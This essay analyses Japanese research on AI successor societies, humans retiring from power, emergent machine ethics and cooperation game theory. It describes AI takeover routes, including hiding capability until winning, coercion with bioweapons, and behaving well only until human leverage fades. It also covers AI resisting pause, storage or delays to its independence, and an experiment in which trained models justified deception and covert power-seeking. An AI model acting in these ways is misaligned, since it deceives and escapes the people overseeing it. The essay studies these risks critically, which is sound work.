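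The weakest step is from number 10 to number 5, because rulers who can use less won't necessarily want to. A society that saved 99% on each agent could instead run a hundred times as many. The authors quote a principle from Steven Dick, a former chief historian at NASA, that intelligence will be improved to the extent that it can be. They expect digital life to follow this principle and keep developing rapidly "until some breaking point is reached". That will probably take more and more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with contentment.

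The diagram also depends on all seven concrete solutions working. If each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all seven working would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The paper gives no probabilities. Some solutions, such as cheap data storage, look almost certain, but others, such as communication reliable enough to create trust, are much more doubtful.

Because the diagram starts from the problems of biological life, it can leave out problems that only digital life has. If every agent shares its design data, a single flaw or malicious program could spread to all of them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a related danger in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI might send out a copy of itself to learn something and later merge with it. The copy could bring back viruses or hidden goals that take over the original, so Sutton expects security to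 become a major concern for such AIs.

### Why agents that can be paused might compete less

Yamakawa and Matsuo expect dormancy to make agents cheaper and also less aggressive, partly because a stored agent can start again, as Yamakawa argued in 2019. They add that such an agent doesn't need to win society's approval, since society would activate it only when it was needed. They conclude that this removes a source of conflict.

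Most agents would be dormant at any given time. The agents that always ran would manage the society's goals, look after the stored agents and reactivate them as needed, and carry on science and technology.

Like the terraforming machines, though, these agents could have reasons to resist storage, and the agents in charge of storage would have enormous power. They could win a dispute by keeping everyone who disagreed with them in storage.

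### Whether software would avoid runaway replication

Software can multiply much faster than any animal. An agent that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would have more than a million copies after 20 days. New hardware would take far longer to build, so the copies would soon compete for computers.

Yamakawa and Matsuo explain that genes that limit resource use can't become the majority in nature, because greedy rivals overwhelm the thrifty groups that carry them. This explanation doesn't depend on biology, so a thousand agents that ran only when society needed them could lose out to a single agent that copied itself whenever it found a spare machine.

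Yamakawa's later papers come closer to recognising this. *Investigating Alternative Futures* (2023) describes digital personalities that can replicate and move freely between machines, and that have little incentive to maintain the hardware they occupy. *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, the 2024 reworking of the preprint, warns that digital life forms that replicate exponentially could enter a conflict "capable of devastating the world". The corresponding sentence in the preprint did not single out digital life.

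Digital life does have an advantage here, because designers could build agents without the urge to reproduce that animals inherit, and a society that allocated all the computers could refuse to run unauthorised copies. But the restraint would then come from good design and strict enforcement, presumably through DGMS, and not simply from being digital.

The preprint is also too pessimistic about people. According to one of its footnotes, some species have fewer offspring and invest more in each when living space is limited. Humans seem to be doing something similar. Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. People may still use up resources if each person consumes more, but that is a different problem from exponential replication, and it has solutions besides humans retiring as rulers.

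### How long humans would be useful

Yamakawa and Matsuo expect digital rulers to see humans much as humans now see other species. People protect animals and plants that are useful or harmless, or that add to biodiversity, and suppress those they consider pests. Yamakawa and Matsuo therefore ask how long humans could remain useful.

At first, humans would still have some mental abilities that digital life lacked, and the relationship would be mutualism, in which both sides gain. The intellectual side of this mutualism would end once computers could fully reproduce human intelligence. Human bodies might remain better than robots at some physical tasks for a while longer, until superior robots arrived or digital life forms could "directly control the human body", a possibility that the paper mentions without comment.

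After that, humans would gain from digital society and give nothing back. Biologists call such a relationship commensalism if the other side is unaffected, as when a bird nests in a tree. Billions of people, however, need farmland, water and energy that digital life could use for something else. According to the paper, even if the society started out with values favourable to humans, there would be no guarantee that it would keep them.

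Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to estimate how long digital life would need human help. The paper lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair, obtaining raw materials and managing the manufacture of its own hardware. Yamakawa had ChatGPT and Gemini rate the difficulty of each on a scale from 1 to 5, for AI with direct human help, with remote help, alone on Earth and alone in space. In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased, and Yamakawa concluded that AI without any help would probably take more than a century to become fully independent.

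The fifth run reversed the pattern. Gemini rated most of the technologies at 2.5 for AI alone in space, which would mean independence within a few decades. Yamakawa looks for reasons why space might really be easier, such as abundant solar energy and no human regulations, but also warns against trusting language models' predictions too much. The warning is justified, since Gemini had produced the usual pattern in an earlier run and so gave opposite answers about whether human help makes the task easier or harder. The estimate of a century also assumes current technology, which a superintelligence might improve quickly.

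Until AI is independent, people could use their physical abilities as a bargaining chip. They could also delay its independence to prolong the mutual benefit, but Yamakawa expects that an AI that wants to survive might resist, which could turn the relationship hostile.

Bargaining would also require people to act together. *Investigating Alternative Futures*, by Yamakawa, lists several ways an AI could prevent this, drawn from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. An AI could offer exclusive benefits to one country or company, win supporters with propaganda, or coerce people by threatening them with biological weapons. It might also hide how intelligent it was until it was sure of winning. If one country accepted its offer and built the robot factories, every other country would lose its bargaining power too.

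### Three stages of retirement

For a path that people might accept, Yamakawa and Matsuo turn to twelve scenarios by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises. They arrange three of them in order:

- **Libertarian utopia.** Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully because everyone respects property rights. This would be easiest while humans and digital life still benefited each other.
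- **Protector god.** As digital life pulls further ahead, it looks after people's happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.
- **Descendants.** AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit. People see them as worthy successors, as parents might see a child who achieves more than they did.

The paper cites an online poll as evidence that people would be relatively receptive, and reports that libertarian utopia came second, protector god third and descendants fifth. The poll accompanied Tegmark's book and was open to anyone. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports results from the first 14,866 respondents, who were probably more interested in AI than most people.

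The respondents were also choosing among separate futures. Someone who liked living alongside AIs under secure property rights did not thereby agree to it as the first of three stages ending in human replacement. The most popular future was an egalitarian utopia, which the paper sets aside as unrealistic because it requires that nobody have an incentive to build superintelligence.

Yamakawa and Matsuo want people to give up power voluntarily and raise digital life "with parental love". They point out that people's concern has grown from the family to the nation and then to humanity, and could grow again to include digital life. But caring about compatriots did not require families to disappear. The middle stage also prepares people poorly for a voluntary exit, because people who doubted that the protector existed could hardly give informed consent to being replaced by it.

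Eight months later, in *Investigating Alternative Futures*, Yamakawa judged the last stage very differently. The paper builds on the life revolution and sorts possible futures by six main questions, such as whether people can stop the race to superintelligence and whether the superintelligence is benevolent. Only two of the five resulting worlds are relatively desirable for humanity, one much like today's and one with a protector god. In the other three, human survival is difficult or impossible. One of these resembles Tegmark's descendants scenario. In that world, the superintelligence concludes that living involves suffering and gently guides humanity to extinction.

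### Digital sapiences

Biological humans would think too slowly to have much influence on digital rulers, so Yamakawa and Matsuo propose representatives called "digital sapiences". These are digital agents with human-like patterns derived from human culture, bodies, brains and genomes. Some would be uploads of particular people. Yamakawa and Matsuo hope these agents would keep digital society interested in biological humans, and perhaps persuade it to continue sustaining and uploading them.

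Speed would make digital sapiences influential but could also separate them from the people they represent. If one thought a thousand times faster than a person, waiting a day for its constituents to answer a question would feel like waiting nearly three years. An ambassador who spent that long abroad without hearing from home might start to see things as the hosts did.

Digital sapiences would also survive only as long as they contributed to digital society. If caring about biological humans made them less useful, they would have to choose between their purpose and their own existence, and those that cared less would be more likely to survive.

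The paper lists five limitations. It does not work out how digital sapiences could stay valuable for as long as possible, and it is unclear whether anyone could finish building them at about the same time as digital life forms. Nobody has identified the technology that would make a digital society self-sustaining, and the three stages are only one example of how to reach a stable one. Finally, the paper does not dispel people's discomfort with the idea that only human-like patterns in a digital society might remain at the end.

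### Whether human-like patterns are human survival

People might hope that humans will survive, or that human culture will. Much of ancient Rome's literature, law and architecture still exists, and people still use some of it, but no Romans are alive. A digital society could similarly preserve every human language and song after the last human had died. That would preserve something valuable, but the people who now fear extinction want humans themselves to survive.

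Uploads of particular people have a stronger claim, but they raise an old puzzle about personal identity. If a machine copied a woman's mind while she was alive, she would have little reason to accept death just because the copy was running. A digital sapience not copied from a particular person would not preserve anyone, however human it seemed, and the definition doesn't require it to feel anything.

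A reader who replied to the forum version of Yamakawa's 2024 paper regards most talk of giving the future to AI as surrender. This reader would accept only "worthy heirs" with fully human minds, able to feel the same emotions and grow in the same ways as humans, whether they were uploads or entirely new designs. The reader fears that harsh economic competition would push digital beings to sacrifice their own values for efficiency, a pressure that digital sapiences would face.

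The reply identifies what is missing from the preprint, but it creates a difficulty for the life revolution. Fully human heirs might inherit the traits that the preprint blames for human conflict, namely the drive to stay alive, the preference for their own kind and the suspicion of others. They would probably also hate being put to sleep whenever society had no use for them, and the reader counts being paused against one's will as a harm. So the more human the heirs are, the less reason there is to expect the peaceful and thrifty society that was supposed to justify the handover.

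### English-language advocates of AI successors

The idea that machines could be humanity's children predates the Japanese preprint. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized it in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes intelligent machines as descendants that will eventually surpass their makers.

Sutton is now one of its most prominent supporters, and told Patel that succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. His conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, and allows for good or bad outcomes.

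Like Yamakawa and Matsuo, Sutton sees a change from replication to design. People can make children without understanding how a mind works, but they design AIs, which will in turn design others. Sutton ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

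Yamakawa and Matsuo disagree with Sutton mainly about control. They start from the danger of destruction and want a system that coordinates every agent's goals. Sutton distrusts central authority and, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), argues that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control. He would rather rely on voluntary cooperation, which would leave a digital society with little protection against an agent that preferred to copy itself.

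Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons but not that they should make people comfortable. Patel argued that regarding AIs as family doesn't settle whether to trust them with power, because the Nazis were human too, and that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind. Patel suggested giving AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with children. Sutton replied by asking whether any values are universal, then suggested that any change should be voluntary.

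According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of a presentation by Sutton but criticised equating intelligence with dominance, calling it a patriarchal way of viewing the world. The objection applies equally to the tigers and elephants in the preprint. A very intelligent being need not want to rule, but if only one of several such beings does, it may end up in power.

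### What the 2024 paper keeps and drops

Yamakawa and Matsuo submitted the life revolution paper to a journal and later withdrew it. Yamakawa then reworked the first half into *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* for a conference on robot ethics. According to a note at the front, the new version puts more emphasis on how the findings contribute to humanity's survival.

| Part of the 2023 preprint | In the 2024 paper |
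|---|---|
| Diagram of 17 problems and solutions | Kept |
| DGMS and dormant agents | Kept |
| Digital life as technological ruler | Kept |
| Survival of information as life's universal goal | Replaced by survival as a common goal |
| Voluntary handover by humans | Dropped |
| Three stages and digital sapiences | Dropped |
| Conclusion | Changed from a call for the life revolution to a claim that digital society could sustain human society |

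The new version still describes digital life as the technological ruler after the explosion of technology, so humans lose power in both versions. But Yamakawa no longer argues that humans should retire and give up that power, which makes the new version much easier to accept. It also leaves out the preprint's description of how humans would live afterwards and its frank discussion of what happens once they are no longer useful.

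The paper also concludes, more modestly, that a properly designed digital society could provide a stable foundation for human society. But stability and peace among the agents would not be enough to support humans, because the 17 solutions would make digital society better at surviving without giving it any reason to devote resources to people.

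## Whether AI societies would develop ethics that protect humans

Even a peaceful and stable digital society would need a reason to spend resources on humans. If humans can't impose one, their survival depends on what its members come to value. Since 2024, Yamakawa has explored the hope that advanced AI would come to care about humans without being forced to, and he and his colleagues have started a research field to study how that might happen.

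### Universal altruism and the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis

In 2024 Yamakawa discussed "universal altruism", which is concern for others regardless of who they are or what they can give in return. Most altruism in nature is narrower. Animals help their relatives, and some help unrelated animals that are likely to return the favour. Humans would not be related to digital agents and would have little to offer them once robots could do all physical work, so only universal altruism would reliably extend to humans.

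Even a superintelligence that cared equally about every mind might not leave people well off, because it would have to count digital minds too. If there were a trillion digital minds and eight billion people, people would make up about 0.8% of the total, and the superintelligence might give them 0.8% of the energy. It might give them less if digital minds could live happily on a thousandth of the energy a human body needs.

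In the 2025 report on an alliance for intelligence advancement, Yamakawa puts forward the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, the idea that advanced AIs may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He offers no evidence about AI for assuming that such convergence is possible, but argues that people should work on that assumption because their efforts would be futile if it were wrong. If convergence is possible, their actions may affect whether it happens, and he considers even an uncertain chance of success worth pursuing.

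When a plan can succeed only if an assumption is true, acting as though it is true is sensible, but that doesn't make the assumption any more likely.

The argument also requires that people can influence whether AI becomes benevolent, not just that convergence is possible. If AI were certain to become benevolent whatever people did, their efforts would make no difference either. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI will never become benevolent, a 20% chance that it will do so regardless, and a 30% chance that it depends on people. If hard work would raise the chance of success in that last case from 40% to 60%, it would raise the overall chance of benevolent AI by 6 percentage points. That would justify an enormous effort, unless the same effort would achieve more if spent on controlling AI or slowing its development.

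Even if AIs would not care about people, people could survive by keeping the AIs under control or never building them. The claim that efforts would be futile without convergence therefore holds only for someone who has given up on both options. Yamakawa evidently hasn't, because his strategies in the report include alignment, several layers of monitoring and control, and diplomacy to keep societies stable. He named the whole plan after the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA), which would be a worldwide liaison body. Only one of his four strategies, "self-evolving machine ethics", relies directly on AIs developing cooperative values for themselves.

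Much therefore depends on what the "certain conditions" are. When Yamakawa and three co-authors set out emergent machine ethics (EME) in December 2025, they listed describing those conditions mathematically as a remaining challenge. They also wrote that convergence "is not inevitable; it is a hope", so the group offers the hypothesis as a reason to do research rather than as a forecast.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

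The best-known reason to doubt the hypothesis is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. For example, a swindler may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do and use that knowledge to steal her savings.

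Endo (2025), one of the four co-authors, accepts the thesis in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* and cites it to support the view that adding knowledge alone does not improve ethical judgement. He concludes that people should actively support an AI's moral development instead of waiting for good values to appear as models become more intelligent.

The thesis does not rule out AIs converging on benevolent values, though, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely to exist. If interaction among AIs weakened destructive values, most surviving AIs might be cooperative, even though a brilliant and cruel one remained possible.

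Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths by reasoning and then act on them. This would require that moral truths exist and that knowing them is enough to motivate any mind, but the second condition is incompatible with the orthogonality thesis. EME doesn't need this assumption because its proposed source of cooperative values is the pressure that agents put on one another.

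Human history gives mixed evidence on where such pressures lead. As knowledge grew, many societies abolished slavery and extended rights to people they had excluded. Over the same period, they also learned to farm animals on an industrial scale, and they now raise and kill tens of billions a year. The people who gained rights, unlike farmed animals, could usually strike, vote, fight or at least argue for themselves.

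### The three parts of emergent machine ethics

EME is the study of how ethical norms might arise among AIs and humans, and how people could influence the process. Its aim is "co-creative ethics", which the four authors define as norms that promote symbiosis and that diverse intelligences form for themselves through interaction. If a society of AIs formed a norm of taking farmland from people whenever it needed room for solar panels, that norm would have emerged from interaction, but it would not count as co-creative ethics because it would not promote symbiosis. The authors recognise that AIs could settle into such a state, and list measuring this risk as another research task.

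Suppose thousands of AI agents buy and sell a country's electricity. In a shortage, would they keep the hospitals supplied even if a factory offered more money?

Ethics emergence dynamics (EED) would study whether AI societies would develop a norm of protecting humans. Researchers would use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find out when the norm appears and when it survives the arrival of a few agents that ignore it. Its proponents consider this the core of the field.

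The inter-intelligence evaluation system (IIES) would help uphold the norm. If one trader cut off a hospital, other traders and human grid engineers could report it, and the system would combine their reports after checking how reliable each source was. Its proposers prefer this to surveillance from a single centre. They also want it to help AIs refuse destructive work such as developing weapons. They don't explain how much a human report would count if a million AIs disagreed with it.

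Human co-creation groundwork (HCG) is the work people would do beforehand. They might use imitation learning to train the AI traders on records of engineers who put hospitals first. With inverse reinforcement learning, the traders would instead infer the engineers' values from their decisions. HCG would also extend Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge its own answers by written principles.

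These are all ordinary alignment methods, as the paper acknowledges, but it argues that HCG uses them for a different purpose. It describes conventional alignment as seeking permanent control from outside, whereas HCG sets starting conditions from which the AIs develop their own ethics. Developers would explain the reasons for a value instead of just imposing it, treat errors as chances to learn, and give the AIs more autonomy over time. The AIs would then use these values to judge one another. Later, humans and AIs would influence each other's ethics, with AIs pointing out inconsistencies in human ethics.

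However, HCG and control could produce exactly the same model by the end of training. They differ in practice afterwards, when people either keep the power to correct the model or deliberately give it up. Giving up that power makes it far more important to align the model well during training, because nobody could repair a mistake later. An engineer who believed in HCG would therefore need reliable alignment methods at least as much as one who believed in control.

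The paper also suggests that how people treat today's AI may shape a superintelligence's view of humanity, and it calls its dialogue-based approach a "strategic choice" with that future relationship in mind. A superintelligence could presumably read this and conclude that people had been kind to earlier AI because they feared a superintelligence. Strategic kindness may still be better than none, since it would at least create a record of people keeping their promises.

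They also suggest using limits on computing power and communication to encourage cooperation, since an agent that can't do everything alone has a reason to work with others. But in Yamakawa's terraforming story, limits of the same kind kept agents from checking one another's goals, and they formed rival groups and fought. Whether scarcity led to cooperation would depend on which resources were scarce and whether the agents could trust one another enough to share them.

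### When a cooperative norm can survive

To find norms that last, the four authors turn to the evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small number of newcomers that behave differently. Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be the average payoff to an agent using strategy *A* against one using *B*. Strategy *A* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *B*, either

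*E*(*A*, *A*) > *E*(*B*, *A*),

or

*E*(*A*, *A*) = *E*(*B*, *A*) and *E*(*A*, *B*) > *E*(*B*, *B*).

Newcomers mostly meet members of the existing population, so their success depends first on how well they do against *A*. If they do as well against *A* as existing members do, the rare meetings with other newcomers determine the outcome.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how cooperation can pass at least part of this test. In this illustration, which is not from the EME paper, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, an agent gets more points by defecting, whatever the other agent does.

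Now suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation yields at least as many points as defection if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, cooperation yields 30 points and defection 14. At *δ* = 0.2, cooperation yields 3.75 points and defection 5.25, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

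Defection can also be stable, because a lone grim player among constant defectors loses the first round and gains nothing afterwards. The same rules can therefore support a cooperative society or a ruthless one, depending on how it starts. Grim players who meet others at random do better than constant defectors once they make up about 6% of the population at *δ* = 0.9, or half at *δ* = 0.6. This supports the authors' emphasis on groundwork, because a modest number of well-trained agents at the beginning could determine which kind of society develops.

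Grim is not evolutionarily stable, even when *δ* is high. Agents that always cooperate do exactly as well as grim players in a peaceful population, so over time they may replace many grim players by chance. Defectors can then exploit these agents, because they never retaliate.

### A party too weak to retaliate

Grim works because a defector loses 4 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 5. Humans facing a superintelligence might be unable to impose such a loss. Suppose that a powerful agent can take 5 points from a weaker party in every round, and that retaliation costs it *h* points in each later round. Exploiting the weaker party is then worth

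5 + *δ*(5 − *h*)/(1 − *δ*),

compared with 3/(1 − *δ*) for cooperating. Cooperation pays at least as well only if *δh* ≥ 2.

| Loss per later round from retaliation (*h*) | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 or less | No probability below 1 is enough |

Exploitation gains the powerful agent 2 points a round, so retaliation that takes away 2 points or less can never outweigh it. If people can do no damage, the agent gets 5 points a round forever instead of 3. A longer future makes this worse for people, because there are more rounds in which the agent can exploit them.

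People have leverage over AI today because they run the power stations and could close the data centres. But an AI that expected them to lose that leverage in ten years would have a reason to behave well until then, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

Other AIs could retaliate on people's behalf, and mutual evaluation seems to rely on something like this. They might do so to protect themselves, because an agent that breaks promises to the weak may also break them to its equals. Many people avoid a neighbour who torments dogs for much the same reason, but few avoid one who eats beef. The members of a society decide which kinds of harm to outsiders count as a warning sign, and a society of AIs might not count taking land from humans as one.

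An AI could also want protection from its own successors. At a panel that SIG-AGI held in August 2025, Endo asked whether an AI that wanted to survive would build a better one that might eliminate it. Such an AI might support a general rule that the strong must spare the weak, which could also benefit humans. Yamakawa replied that he thought a new version would first run with restrictions in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. He expected containment to help between one generation of AI and the next, where the gap in ability is smaller than between humans and superintelligence. If containment works well enough, the older AI has less need for a rule that protects the weak.

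### What instrumental convergence would make AIs want

The group uses instrumental convergence to explain both why control will fail and why AIs might cooperate. Inoue does both in one short paper, combining the argument about a stable network with the claim that advanced AIs would seek to control humans, who are an uncertain factor in their plans.

The same AI could have reason both to cooperate with other AIs and to restrict humans. An AI that runs a steelworks has a reason to cooperate with the AI that supplies its electricity, particularly if that AI could cut it off. It has an equally good reason to put up a fence if people keep wandering onto the site. Instrumental convergence gives an AI reason to cooperate with those who can help or harm it and to manage everyone else, so it favours humans only while they can help or harm the AI.

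The panellist Naoto Iwahashi, of Okayama Prefectural University, argued that people should give AI the motive of preventing human catastrophes and design its motives carefully, since an AI that created its own motives would be very risky. Yamakawa replied that the motive to avoid catastrophe might arise naturally through instrumental convergence.

AI societies could plausibly develop ethics that protect humans from disasters that would also harm AI. A nuclear war would destroy data centres, so an AI would want to prevent one, though it might do so by taking control of every nuclear-armed government. A pandemic would not damage data centres, so once AI no longer needed human workers, instrumental convergence would give it no reason to develop a vaccine. Iwahashi's proposal covers both cases, but it requires people to succeed at alignment.

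Yamakawa also hopes that AI would value diversity because it makes survival more likely, the reason he gave in 2017. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand this and preserve various things, but said it was still unclear how far it would go. A few thousand people, or even a store of human DNA and a copy of the world's libraries, might provide most of the diversity that an AI could use. An AI might therefore preserve diversity without protecting most people, much as people keep seeds of rare plants in vaults but still build houses where the plants grew.

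### Ethics among beings that can be copied

Norms that worked well for AIs might also seem monstrous to people. At the panel, Endo brought up a dilemma that psychologists use to study moral reasoning, in which a man steals the only drug that would save his dying wife because he cannot afford it. Yamakawa pointed out that if the wife were an AI, her husband might be able to suspend her and restart her later. Much of the urgency would then disappear, along with much of the case for stealing.

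An audience member suggested that AIs might adopt a strategy of many births and many deaths, and Yamakawa agreed that they could. Jellyfish produce vast numbers of young, few of which survive, while humans have few children and devote much effort to each. He argued that human social ethics rests on the human strategy. A society whose members could be easily copied and deleted might protect the whole and care little about individuals, as a bee colony does. He also expected that only about 10 to 100 AIs would make the final decisions, because with more AIs it would be likelier that some would go out of control or conspire.

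Research on EED already includes this possibility. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* describes "comparative life-form studies", which examine why life on Earth might develop systems that protect individuals while AI develops systems that optimise the collective. The report calls EED descriptive and value-neutral. This is sensible for a science, but it means that EED could succeed by showing that AI societies tend towards norms that do not protect humans. Changing that outcome would then be left to the groundwork, and therefore to methods borrowed from alignment.

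### Teaching models to reason morally

The January 2026 workshop in Singapore brought EME together with formal methods, which specify ethical rules for a machine and check mathematically that it follows them. The EME paper had placed formal methods within the control paradigm, but *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, by Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, calls for the two approaches to work "in tandem". The organisers accepted 11 of the 23 papers they received.

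*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* reports an experiment in which Endo tried to raise language models to the highest stage of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which classifies the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a person at stage 1 might say no because he would go to prison. A person at stage 6 would appeal to universal principles such as justice and human dignity.

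Endo used GPT-4o to write 50 moral dilemmas, which an expert checked. The models answered each dilemma in their usual way and then rewrote the answer to fit stage 6. Endo trained them to produce the rewritten answers and then to prefer those over the originals. Two reviewers scored each model's reasoning on 20 new dilemmas.

To test whether the models would also behave better, Endo gave them 40 prompts that assigned them a role and permitted them to deceive in order to survive or gain power. One was a request for a plan to "eliminate human interference". A reply counted as deceptive if the model complied with the request.

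| Model | Average moral stage, before and after | Deceptive replies out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 → 6.0 | Fell from 25 to 5 |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 → 6.0 | Fell from 18 to 9 |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 → 5.6 | 35 after training |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 → 5.8 | 30 after training |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 → 5.7 | Rose from 9 to 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 → 5.8 | Rose from 16 to 20 |

Every model learned to talk as if it had high principles, but only GPT-4o became clearly less deceptive. The larger Qwen model's increase in deception could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). Its replies were still worrying, because the trained Qwen models often justified manipulation or secretly seeking power as serving a "higher ethical purpose".

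The comparison between models is not quite fair because Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, but trained Llama and Qwen with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. He suggests that this more limited training may explain why Llama's and Qwen's behaviour didn't improve. The prompts also explicitly allowed deception, so the experiment measured whether a model's principles would override its instructions, not how often it would deceive people unprompted.

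The results nevertheless show a problem for both the groundwork and mutual evaluation. Someone who checked only the models' moral reasoning would have approved all of them. If AIs judged one another by the reasons they gave, an agent that had learned to describe a power grab as just could get a good evaluation.

### Cooperation in simulated societies

Endo trained each model separately towards a standard that humans had chosen, so his experiment did not test whether ethics would emerge from interaction between models. Other researchers have studied that question by putting language models together in groups.

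Groups of models can develop shared habits. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents meet in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. Whole populations settled on one name with nobody in charge. A population could develop a strong collective bias towards one name even when individual agents had none, and a committed minority could get everyone else to switch. Testing each agent alone would therefore not reveal what the group would do.

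A convention such as driving on the left is much easier to keep than an ethical norm, because nobody gains by breaking it once everyone else follows it. An agent can gain from breaking an ethical norm, at least for a while, as when it cuts off a hospital to sell its electricity to a factory.

When agents can gain by defecting, the results depend heavily on the situation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason step by step first. It also cites earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning were less cooperative. This counts against the idea that intelligence alone makes an AI kinder, although a model may simply recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer, which is to defect. The paper then compares mechanisms that could sustain cooperation, which implies that a society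 of such agents would need good institutions as well as good members.

A simulation of how morality evolves had more encouraging results. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, found that selfish agents did badly, partly because of a "self-purging effect" among them. The result held for several underlying language models. However, having to judge others' conduct also put moral agents at a disadvantage.

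The difference between these results fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation benefits the agents only if they are likely to meet again. But the agents in all these experiments run on models that learned from human writing, which is full of promises, friendships and revenge. The models may have already learned some of the cooperation that seems to emerge from people's writing. AIs that learned mainly from one another, or from trial and error in factories and markets, might behave differently.

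A test closer to the human situation would include a weak group that the others could exploit without losing anything. Researchers could let the strong agents develop norms for a while, then see whether those norms protected the weak group too, and whether they still did when its land or electricity became valuable.

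## Programmes for living with superintelligence: research, monitoring and treaties

Nobody knows yet whether powerful AIs would develop norms that protect a weak group such as humans. Yamakawa and his colleagues want people to prepare in the meantime, and have proposed a research agenda, rights for AI, a public manifesto, a worldwide network of AIs that police one another, and a treaty. The group designed these proposals for a world in which people have lost power over AI, but most of them require people to act before that happens.

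### Three areas of research

Yamakawa divides Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS) into analysing superintelligence, guiding it and strengthening humans.

Researchers who analysed superintelligence would try to work out what it is likely to want and do. They would study what might destabilise a society of superintelligences. People tend to underestimate the chance of a disaster, which psychologists call normalcy bias. Yamakawa suggests that a superintelligence wouldn't have this bias and so might be too cautious. If it were very cautious, it might forbid anything that people could conceivably use against it. Researchers would also study whether a superintelligence would demonstrate its abilities to discourage people from rebelling, though Yamakawa calls this speculative. He also proposes assessing threats from extraterrestrial intelligence, reasoning that if some form of life survives the singularity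 on Earth, similar cases may exist around other stars.

Guidance means influencing a superintelligence in people's favour. Yamakawa wants researchers to find ways to manage its takeoff, the period before it becomes stable and independent, when its goals might still shift. He also suggests using an AGI modelled on the human brain as an interpreter between people and the superintelligence. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (roughly, "Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) adds that such an AGI could think like a human at close to a superintelligence's speed. But an interpreter that fast might lose touch with the people it speaks for, as might the digital sapiences of the life revolution.

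One of the guidance themes could backfire. Yamakawa wants people to invest beforehand in basic physics, particularly materials, so that slow experiments don't delay a superintelligence's growth. He wants it to be ready for outside threats as soon as possible. But slow experiments are one of Takahashi's obstacles to a takeover by a single AI, and they keep AI dependent on people for longer. Removing this obstacle early makes sense only if people already know that the superintelligence is friendly.

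Strengthening humans includes finding a purpose in life when traditional work is no longer necessary, passing on culture, and decentralising society so that one faulty AI can't bring everything down. The philosopher Deguchi, who is outside the group, raises a similar concern in *人とAIのあるべき関係* (roughly, "The proper relationship between people and AI"), warning of "human unemployment", in which people lose their self-esteem and their sense of being irreplaceable as well as their jobs. An obedient AI could cause these problems too, so the research would be useful whether or not control fails. Yamakawa also suggests settling in space, but concedes that this might not help against a superintelligence that actively wanted to harm people.

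In the call for papers for PSS 2025 (2024), the field's first workshop, Yamakawa argued that the work becomes more important as humanity's chance of survival gets smaller. Raising the chance from 1% to 10%, for example, would multiply it by ten. But this adds nine percentage points, so humanity gains as much as it would if the chance rose from 50% to 59%. A very low starting chance may also mean that nothing people do makes much difference.

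### What humans are worth to an AI

Yamakawa wants researchers to estimate how valuable humans would be to a superintelligence, because it might do more for people if it got something from them. His examples of what humans can provide are physical labour, human culture as a reference for AI ethics, and records of human games, which AlphaGo used in its early training. Researchers could then estimate when AI would stop needing humans.

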